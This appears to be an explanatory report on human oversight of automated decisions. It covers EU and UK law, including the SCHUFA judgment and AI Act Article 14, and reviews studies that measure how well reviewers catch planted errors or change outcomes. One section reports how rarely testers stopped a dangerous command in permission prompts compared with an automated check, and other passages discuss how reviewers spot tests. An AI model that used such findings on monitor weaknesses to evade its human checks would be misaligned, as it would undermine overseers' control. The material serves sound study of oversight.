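Under 2017 guidelines from EU data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every score without looking. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) explains that human involvement must be more than "a token review" for a decision not to count as "solely" automated.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

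The court ruled that calculating SCHUFA's score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. An employee's signature at the bank therefore does not take the score outside Article 22, because SCHUFA's decision was complete before the employee saw it. If the court had accepted the argument that SCHUFA decided nothing, SCHUFA would not have had to give OQ an explanation, and the lender could not have given one because it generally doesn't know how the score works.

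To judge how strongly lenders relied on the score, the court used the referring German court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score is insufficient. This roughly means that the low-side override rate was almost zero. A bank that approved 10 of every 1,000 applicants whose scores were too low would have a rate of 1% and would surely meet the test. The judgment sets no threshold, so it is unclear whether a bank that approved 100 or 300 of them would meet it too.

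A low override rate can therefore work against a company legally, even if the bank checked every file and agreed with the score each time. Such checks would make little difference to OQ, since the score settled her application either way and she had no way to challenge it. The SCHUFA test measures how much a score influences the outcome, not how many of the score's errors the bank would catch.

Penalties under Article 22 can be large. The Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and 171 French drivers complained. Part of the fine was for telling drivers too little about this. Uber has appealed. Because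 the authority found that the decisions were fully automated, the case does not settle how much a reviewer has to do before a decision stops being automated.

### Oversight rules that start in 2027

For high-risk uses such as credit scoring, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives overseers the power to overrule and stop a system. It also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits.

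These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for credit scoring and similar systems, but an amending regulation postponed them when it came into force on July 27, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports. The new date is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, it is August 2, 2028. The business federation FEDIL includes human oversight and automatic logging among the postponed duties, so a lender that buys a scoring system has at least another year before EU law requires it to keep the logs that could be used to calculate an override rate.

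McClune (2026) complains in an opinion piece, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, that the law requires someone with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system, but that nobody explains how to do this or who the person should be. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because a law that covers both exam marking and border control can hardly set how many minutes a reviewer should spend on each case. But a company could satisfy much of Article 14 with a well-designed screen and a training course, and neither would show that its reviewers catch errors.

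Green raised a more basic objection in a 2022 review, summarised by Crick (2026) in *Human rights in the loop*, of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Such policies often rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. The promise of a human check may also make a flawed system look acceptable. On this view, the requirement can do harm even if everyone follows it, because an agency might otherwise not have used the system.

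### What the UK means by meaningful

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on February 5, 2026. The new rules generally allow machines alone to make significant decisions, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. People subject to such a decision have the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

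These rights do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced the result. An organisation can therefore avoid the safeguards by adding a reviewer whose involvement is meaningful. A conscientious reviewer might meet that standard without catching any errors.

Huq argues that an older rule could partly fill this gap when a public body makes the decision. In 1976, the House of Lords considered a minister's order forcing the council of Tameside, in northern England, to go ahead with a school reform. The minister doubted that the council could select pupils for its grammar schools in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. But he had never found out whether it could manage without them. The case established that officials must take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a decision. Huq thinks an official who relies heavily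 on an AI recommendation should also ask whether the system is reliable and suited to the task.

That would give the official a reason to ask for the error rate, which few reviewers know. However, courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries were enough. Huq is also proposing how judges should apply the rule to AI, not reporting a case in which they have. The duty binds public authorities but not banks.

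Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the question in a report of September 14, 2026. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes its view that merely putting a person in the loop does not amount to "meaningful human involvement". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that reviewers must also have permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available.

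The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises the freedom of large technology companies to pass liability on to organisations that use their products and are often less able to spot the risks. A vendor can do this by promising that the customer's staff will check every output, which protects the vendor whether or not the staff check anything.

The committee made 20 formal recommendations, including a dedicated AI law, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent regulator, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. None of them is law. The government had two months to reply but made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

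| | Status in early December 2026 | What matters |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the SCHUFA judgment | In force | Whether a machine alone made the decision, or produced a score that a lender draws strongly on |
| UK rules on automated decisions | In force since February 5, 2026 | Whether a person was meaningfully involved |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Whether a person is able to understand, overrule and stop the system |
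| UK committee's view of meaningful involvement | Not law | Whether the reviewer is informed and independent |

None of these tests sets a minimum catch rate. A buyer who wants one has to put it in the contract.

### Signs that the demand exists only on paper

Suppose a contract for a system that decides insurance claims promises that "a qualified employee reviews every decision". If the system makes 600 decisions a day and the insurer assigns one employee with seven working hours, each review can last 42 seconds on average. Anyone who knows the number of decisions and reviewers can calculate this without seeing the claims. A buyer who cared about the review would have set a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer, and budgeted for the staff.

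The contract may also include no test of whether the reviewers notice errors, and a signature shows only that someone clicked. If nobody at the buyer knows how many wrong decisions the reviewers stopped last year, or how to find out, nobody has been checking what the company paid for. Citigroup's auditors found a similar gap in the bank's checks on traders' overrides.

Even a buyer that runs tests may attach no consequence to the results. A serious contract would specify what happens if reviewers miss too many errors, such as pausing the system, adding staff or lowering the vendor's fee. An employer also discourages the reviews it promised if employees must justify every disagreement with the system but never have to justify agreeing, as in Poland's job centres.

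Other signs are in the software. The reviewer's screen may show the recommendation without the evidence, or have an "approve all" button that clears a whole page of cases. Individual employees may be able to switch the review off, as many Claude Code users did, without anyone in charge knowing. An auditor can check each of these in an afternoon by sitting next to a reviewer and comparing the settings with the contract.

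None of this proves that human control is nominal. Some conscientious people review well under a vague contract, and people can ignore a detailed one. Some buyers also want a reviewer for reasons other than catching errors. Crick cites research by Crootof and colleagues (2023) on the different roles people play in automated systems, which include justifying decisions, answering for them and slowing them down. A company that wanted someone to answer for its decisions has that even if the reviewer never stops a bad one, but in that case it should not tell customers or regulators that the reviewer keeps people safe.

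A buyer's response to a vendor's change can also show how much the buyer cares about the review. When Anthropic's email about auto mode reaches an Enterprise customer whose policy requires a person to approve every command, the administrator has to keep the prompts, rewrite the policy or find another safeguard. If nobody at the company notices that the new default conflicts with the policy, the requirement had probably stopped affecting anyone's work well before the email arrived.

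## Testing reviewers with planted errors

A buyer who writes a minimum catch rate into a contract needs a way to measure it. Testers can plant errors, so that they know which outputs are wrong, and count how many the reviewers stop.

### How a test works

Suppose a lender wants to test the employees who check its software's loan decisions. The tester first picks a mistake the software could plausibly make, such as approving someone because it read a yearly income as a monthly one. A competent reviewer should be able to find the mistake from the information on the screen, because otherwise missing it wouldn't be evidence of inattention.

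The tester then adds such files to the normal workload at a known rate, say one in 100. Staff can be told that the lender runs tests, but not which files are tests. The files should arrive at random times, so the results cover late afternoons, when reviewers may be tired, as well as mornings.

A planted error must do no harm if the reviewer misses it. A lender can plant an error in a file for an invented applicant and make sure that approving the file releases no money. An airline cannot plant a faulty autopilot command on a passenger flight, so it has to use a simulator, where pilots already expect something to go wrong.

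The tester records whether the reviewer rejected the file and why. If the planted error is a misread income, a reviewer who rejects the applicant for having changed jobs recently has stopped the loan but has not found the error. The tester also needs to know how the same reviewer treats correct outputs, because someone who rejected every file would reject every one with a planted error.

### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

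Two rates describe the results:

Catch rate (H) = planted errors stopped ÷ planted errors shown

False alarm rate (F) = correct outputs stopped ÷ correct outputs shown

Signal detection theory uses the share of wrong outputs a reviewer stops and the share of right outputs they stop to calculate two other measures. *Sensitivity* (d′) is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. *Bias* (c) is how much evidence the reviewer needs before stopping an output.

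d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 stops right and wrong outputs equally often, so the review is no better than chance. A reviewer with a positive c is reluctant to stop outputs, and one with a negative c stops them readily. The formulas assume that a reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs, which is only roughly true of real people.

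In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) collected the data needed for this calculation. They studied radiologists, who look for rare cancers much as a reviewer looks for rare errors. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital, using fictitious names and keeping the results out of the official records. The planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case was planted. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, knowing it was a study.

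| | Ordinary work (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | 88% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 27% |
| z(H) | 0.52 | 1.17 |
| z(F) | −0.84 | −0.61 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Bias, c | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work but 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. The change in bias (c) suggests they wanted stronger evidence before flagging a case when cancer was rare. Their sensitivity (d′) was also lower in ordinary work, but that difference could be chance. With only 50 cases of each kind, the margin of error on the d′ from ordinary work is about ±0.5. The margin on c is half as wide, so the shift in bias is more convincing.

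The two settings also differed in that no patient depended on the laboratory readings. But many of the missed cancers were plainly visible to someone looking for them. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 that the radiologists had missed at work. A company that tests its reviewers on a batch in which half the outputs are wrong will therefore probably overestimate how many errors they catch on an ordinary day.

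### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

For its August 2026 experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on a coding task in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did nothing harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

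Only 143 of them stopped the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The usual formula gives the 95% confidence interval:

0.136 ± 1.96 × √(0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 1,053) = 0.136 ± 0.021

If the experiment were repeated with similar testers, chance alone would probably not move the result far outside the range of 11.5% to 15.7%. This range accounts for chance differences in who took part, but not for differences between the experiment and real work.

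Anthropic also ran the automated check behind auto mode on the same commands, and it stopped 937 of them (89%). The testers approved 800 of those and stopped the other 137. They also stopped six that the check let through, for a total of 143.

| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check stopped it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check let it through | 6 | 110 |

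The check alone would have stopped 937 commands, and requiring human approval as well would have raised that to 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check also caught, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. A company that keeps human approval as a backstop for an automated check should therefore test people on the errors the check misses, because their average catch rate may overstate how many of those they catch.

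Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's catch rate stayed flat. This fits the idea that people stop reading after many harmless prompts. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who had reached 50 prompts may have been working faster from the start. Anthropic did not report how many testers were in each group, so we can't calculate a confidence interval for the 5%.

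Anthropic also did not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands in the experiment. If they rejected 3% of them, the share of prompts that Claude Code users reject in ordinary use, their d′ would be about 0.8. If they rejected 13.6% of harmless commands too, it would be zero. The automated check's 89% also needs to be compared with how often it blocks harmless commands, since a check that blocked every command would score 100%.

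The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. People who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, but these testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs and had little to lose if a command deleted it. A developer protecting two years of work might read more closely. The testers may also have been worse than experienced developers at recognising a dangerous command. Because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, it would be worth having an independent group repeat the test with developers working on their own projects.

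People do much better in some other settings. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule a system's wrong advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases, so they did overrule it more than half the time. Reading the mammogram was those physicians' whole task, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone who is trying to finish something else. The 13.6% applies best to people clicking through prompts and would be a poor estimate for a loan officer who spends half an hour with each applicant.

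### An AI that gets worse during the test

Testers can also degrade a whole system to see whether its users notice. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises one such experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%.

The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. If the AI was wrong every time in the last block, each correct answer there had to contradict it, so the physicians caught about 58% of its errors. That is far higher than the testers' 13.6%, but the physicians still gave a wrong answer in about four cases in ten. The AI got worse as the session went on, so fatigue may account for some of the decline.

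Only six physicians (12.5%) said without prompting that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said so. Many physicians must therefore have corrected individual mistakes without concluding that the AI was failing. This is a separate weakness for a hospital, because a doctor who reports a failing system can have it switched off for everyone, rather than just helping one patient by correcting a diagnosis.

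Some of the physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer, which is often suggested as a way to keep reviewers independent. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, the gap is weak evidence that the method does harm, but it does not support the claim that the method protects against a failing system. Neely notes that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that the AI failed much more abruptly than most systems do.

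### Planted weapons at airport security

Airports have routinely used planted errors for many years. *Threat image projection* software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener checks the image again without it. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag. The task is similar to a reviewer's because there are thousands of harmless images for every dangerous one, although the screener is not overruling a machine.

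Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum catch rate for planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 1,199,838 planted images and 728 screeners. The target was to plant an image in 2.9% of bags. Airports use the scores to judge individual screeners, so the researchers asked how many images it takes before differences in score reflect differences in skill. They repeatedly split each screener's results in half and checked how well the halves agreed.

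When the average catch rate was below 90%, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. As the average rose, scores bunched near the top, and by the last half-year the same reliability took 189 images. The researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score can have consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728 images, depending on the period, and the average screener saw 345 in six months. An airport that retrains people based on a six-month score will therefore sometimes retrain the wrong people.

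Screeners' scores on planted images predict how they handle real threats. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, and screeners who did better on planted images were more likely to find these items. However, screeners overall found only 79% of the real items on average, a lower share than for planted images. The data also contain no usable false alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for other reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid.

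Even an established test can lapse. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, GAO, found that nearly 14% of US airports had reported no image projection results for fiscal year 2013. Some new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software, so the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had switched the tests off on them for an extended period. The TSA also had no process for checking that every airport had sent its results. GAO later recorded that the TSA had fixed the reporting as recommended.

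### What a perfect score is worth

A reviewer who catches every planted error may still miss a good many real ones, because the test may have been too short. If a reviewer misses a share m of errors, the chance of catching all n planted errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate that would leave only a 5% chance of a perfect score:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The shortcut works well for 30 or more tests.

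| Planted errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the shortcut gives 30%) |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 files a day and the lender plants an error in 1% of them. The lender would need 300 working days without a miss, more than a year, to show that the reviewer misses no more than 1% of such errors. If it planted errors in 5% of the files, it would need 60 working days.

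A team of 20 reviewers could complete 300 tests in 15 days at the lower rate, but the result would apply only to the team as a whole. Each reviewer would have seen just 15 planted errors, and someone who misses one error in ten has about a 21% chance of catching all 15, so the team could easily get a perfect score with such a reviewer on it.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center began planting fake evidence among its real cases in 2015. By the end of 2018, its analysts had completed 901 of these tests, and the laboratory judged every result satisfactory. By the 3/n rule, the highest plausible failure rate is 0.33%. It rises to 0.37% if we exclude the 51 cases that analysts recognised as tests and the 40 in which they knew they were taking part.

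The bound is much weaker for individual departments. The firearms section completed only 25 of the fully blind tests, so its failure rate could be as high as about 12%. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. In one test, a supervisor and an analyst overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint processing. In another, an analyst captured only part of some text messages. The laboratory changed its procedures after both tests. Counting these two as failures would raise the upper bound for all 901 tests to about 0.7%.

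### When reviewers recognise the test

Planted errors measure ordinary attention only if they look like ordinary errors. If reviewers recognise some of the tests and always catch those, the result will be too high:

Measured catch rate = share recognised + (1 − share recognised) × catch rate on the rest

At the Houston laboratory, analysts in the seized-drugs section recognised 11% of the planted tests as tests. If a lender's reviewers also recognised 11% of its planted files, caught the errors in all of those, and caught 60% of planted errors overall, they would have caught only about 55% of the errors in the planted files they took to be real.

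Reviewers can recognize a test from very small clues. Houston's analysts spotted some tests because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. One noticed that the fingerprints on a crowbar were in places where nobody would hold it. Another thought that a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that it was a test, although she had never examined that gun. In a software company or a bank, the clue might be a customer with no history or a file created at an odd hour.

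The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. Hundl and colleagues used the analysts' explanations for their guesses to make later tests more realistic. A tester also needs a count of spotted tests to use the formula above. But the reward made analysts more alert to the program, and looking for signs of a test is different from looking for errors in the evidence.

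Airport screeners see many unrealistic tests. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images, the screeners judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. A follow-up experiment with 83 screeners, reported in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), found that weapons lying at an odd angle to everything else were easier to find, but the researchers estimated that removing this flaw would raise the miss rate at the airport studied only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

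Reviewers may also recognise the people who run the test. Local TSA staff used to organise covert tests at their own airports, and in 2015 a contractor repeated them at 40 airports. According to GAO, screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. TSA officials already suspected that some airports were not keeping their tests secret, and staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding people to pose as passengers whom the screeners would not know. Local managers also have little reason to make a test harder if a poor result reflects badly on them. A company that wants a trustworthy catch rate should have someone outside the reviewers' department choose and plant the errors, as Houston does.

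### Testing changes attention

Planting errors makes errors more common, and people search differently when they expect to find something. Airports use image projection partly because this keeps screeners alert. A catch rate measured during frequent testing may therefore not hold after the tests stop.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search a screen of shapes for a rare letter. Adding trials in which the letter was always present, followed by feedback, made the students better at finding it in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the students improved because the letter seemed more common, and that the feedback was not essential.

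The benefit did not carry over to other targets. When students looked for either a T or an O and every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. In a version with eye tracking, where 80% of the planted targets were of one kind, students looked first at shapes resembling that kind and did not examine more shapes overall. These were short sessions with simple letters, so experienced reviewers may respond differently. But if a lender's planted errors are all misread incomes, its reviewers may get better at checking incomes but still miss forged employment letters, and the lender's measured catch rate would show only the improvement.

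Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted image. They recommend also keeping covert tests with real objects, partly so that screeners continue to expect real threats.

Planting errors more often produces results faster but can change reviewers' habits. Evans and colleagues planted cases rarely enough to leave the radiologists' habits alone, and needed nine months to collect 100 results from a whole department. An airport that plants an image in about 3% of bags gets results much faster, but its screeners see weapons far more often than they would without the tests. A lender could plant familiar errors often to keep its reviewers alert, add a few errors of a new kind each month, and count the two separately. If reviewers caught 90% of the familiar errors and 30% of the new ones,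 the 30% would be the better guide to how they would handle a fault nobody had thought to test.

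## Estimating how much the human changes outcomes

Planted errors show how many known mistakes reviewers stop, but not how much reviewers change decisions in their everyday work. Measuring that would require knowing whether a different machine output in the same case would have changed the final decision, and whether that decision would have been better. Nobody can observe this directly.

Whether the human controls a decision is a separate question from whether the human improves it. Suppose a loan officer approves an application that the software recommended approving. The officer controls that decision if they would have approved the application even against the software's advice. If they would have followed either recommendation, the software controls it. An officer who decided by tossing a coin would also be independent of the software, but would make bad decisions.

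### Agreement without influence

People can agree with a machine most of the time without it influencing them much. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first court hearing either releases an arrested person on a signature or demands cash bail, and a risk assessment tool recommends one or the other. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from a randomised trial in which the judge saw the recommendation in about half the cases.

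The judge's decision matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time when the recommendation was hidden and 75.5% of the time when the judge could see it. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only about 6 cases in 100. Most of the agreement would have happened anyway, so the 75.5% rate doesn't show how often the judge deferred to the tool. Seeing the recommendation may have changed more than 6 decisions in 100, because some could have moved away from it, offsetting others that moved toward it.

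A company can run the same test by hiding its software's output from reviewers in a random share of cases. If reviewers still agree with the software almost as often, they were mostly reaching the same answers on their own. If they agree much less often, they were relying on the software.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

It is harder to find out whether the decisions were better, because a decision often determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A bank has no repayment record for an applicant it refused, and a court never learns whether a person it detained would have come back for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

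Comparing overrides with cases where people followed the machine is misleading. In a bail study described below, people whom judges released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested than people released in line with it. The algorithm had rated the first group as riskier, so this gap doesn't show that the judges chose badly. The useful comparison is with the other high-risk people, but the judges had detained them, so their outcomes on release are unknown.

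Court records alone can't establish whether a judge's overrides are better than chance, because they don't include what detained people would have done if released. Suppose an algorithm advises detaining 200 people, and a judge releases 100 of them, 30 of whom miss court or are rearrested. If 60 of the 100 detained people would have done the same, releasing people at random from the 200 would have produced a rate of 45%, so the judge did better than chance. If only 10 would have, the random rate would have been 20%, and the judge did worse.

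The problem also affects tests of the machine. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing credit algorithms on approved applicants misrepresents the algorithms' accuracy for all applicants. Filling in rejected applicants' missing outcomes from similar approved applicants doesn't solve this if the officer saw something that isn't in the records. Researchers can then often calculate only a range of possible answers, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does for some error measures.

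Random assignment gets around much of the problem. Suppose a lender hides the credit score from its officers for a random half of applicants. Neither half's number of wrong decisions is known, but the difference between them is:

Wrong decisions = refusals + 2 × loans that default − all applicants who would default

The formula counts wrong approvals, which are loans that default, and wrong refusals. Wrong refusals are all refusals minus the refusals of bad applicants. The number of bad applicants refused is the total number of bad applicants minus those who got loans. That total is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both halves, so it cancels out when the halves are compared.

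| Per 1,000 applicants | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 280 | 300 |
| Loans that default | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions | 400 minus the unknown number | 380 minus the unknown number |

In this example, showing the score prevents 20 wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants, regardless of how many would have defaulted. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. They also estimated that the tool alone would tend to do worse than the judge, largely because it would impose cash bail too often.

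Even complete outcome data can mislead if the person's aim differs from the one the machine was built for. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the omitted payoff problem in *Man and Machine*. A sentencing judge considers punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime, so a judge who departs from a risk score has not necessarily predicted badly. Bail decisions are easier to assess where the law requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial.

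### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, once gave child-welfare staff wrong risk scores. Doing this deliberately would have been unethical because children's safety depends on the staff's decisions. The county's hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. It labels the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

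For a time, the software misread some of its data, often recording a zero where a family had a relevant history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

Workers did more than follow the displayed score. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one shown and about 30% of the others. Later events supported these choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the others in that range.

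Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of the mistaken labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. For displayed scores below the top range, the researchers found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates.

The study also came close to testing how workers would treat the same case if the tool gave a different output. Among reports that should have been labelled mandatory, workers investigated about the same share whether the displayed score was high or low. This suggests the display had little effect, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in the share of such reports investigated, from 58% to 71%, when the county introduced the tool. Workers may have learned from the tool which families it rated high-risk and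 used that knowledge even when the score was wrong. The reports with faulty scores may also have differed from the rest, because the fault did not occur at random.

The workers had unusually good conditions for catching errors. They had heard the call, could look up the correct records in the county's database, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers trained since then might not do as well. The study also counted a score as wrong if it differed from the tool's intended calculation, so it doesn't show how workers handle scores that are calculated correctly but are still wrong about the family.

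### Judges against the algorithm they overrule

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated whether overrides improved bail decisions in a large US city, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges had real authority to override the algorithm, and did so for 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

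To judge the overrides, the researchers needed to know how many people would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had decided alone. Judges in the same shift received cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. Some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released.

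They repeated the calculation for people below each of the algorithm's risk cutoffs so that they could compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Otherwise, a judge who was more lenient than the algorithm's designers might look like a bad predictor of risk. The algorithm recommended releasing just over 80% of defendants. If the court had released only those defendants, the estimated misconduct rate would have been 13.8%.

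On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% figure is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. But the judges' overall results also suggest they did worse than random selection, because 15.9% of the people they released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% for defendants as a whole.

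The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the judges who did worse, and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so a court administrator could not have used override rates to tell which judges to trust.

The better and worse judges differed more in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but the sample had only 62 judges, so there could easily be exceptions.

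The result depends on the trend line, because no judge released everyone. But when the researchers instead used the most lenient judges and assumed the best or worst about the defendants those judges detained, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without the random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse, depending on how the detained people would have behaved.

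The value of an override depends on the tool as well as the person. The Dane County tool did worse than the judge, so it would be wrong to conclude that judges should never overrule software. This city also couldn't have used the study to remove bad judges. They averaged about 610 cases each, and the estimates were generally too imprecise to show how well any one judge did.

### Two scores for the same applicant

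Some decisions have no agreed right answer. A university choosing which students to admit weighs talent, background and its own needs, and can't later check whether it should have admitted someone. But it can still find out whether a machine is influencing its staff's decisions.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run during the 2022 admissions cycle at a selective US university. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy that rated each applicant from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score to show admissions officers. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, and for these applicants it was random whether officers saw the higher or the lower score. The researchers considered this more ethical than inventing a bad score, because neither model was known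 to be inferior.

The officers admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points had a standard error of 0.33, so it could be due to chance. Yet applicants with higher displayed scores were much more likely to get in. An auditor who looked only at that pattern might have concluded that the scores caused it, when the officers' decisions and the models' scores largely reflected the same strengths in the applications.

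The experiment does not rule out a modest influence. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, and a 1.1-point increase would raise an applicant's chance of admission by roughly a quarter. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and other materials to read, and the university used the scores mainly to help them decide where to focus.

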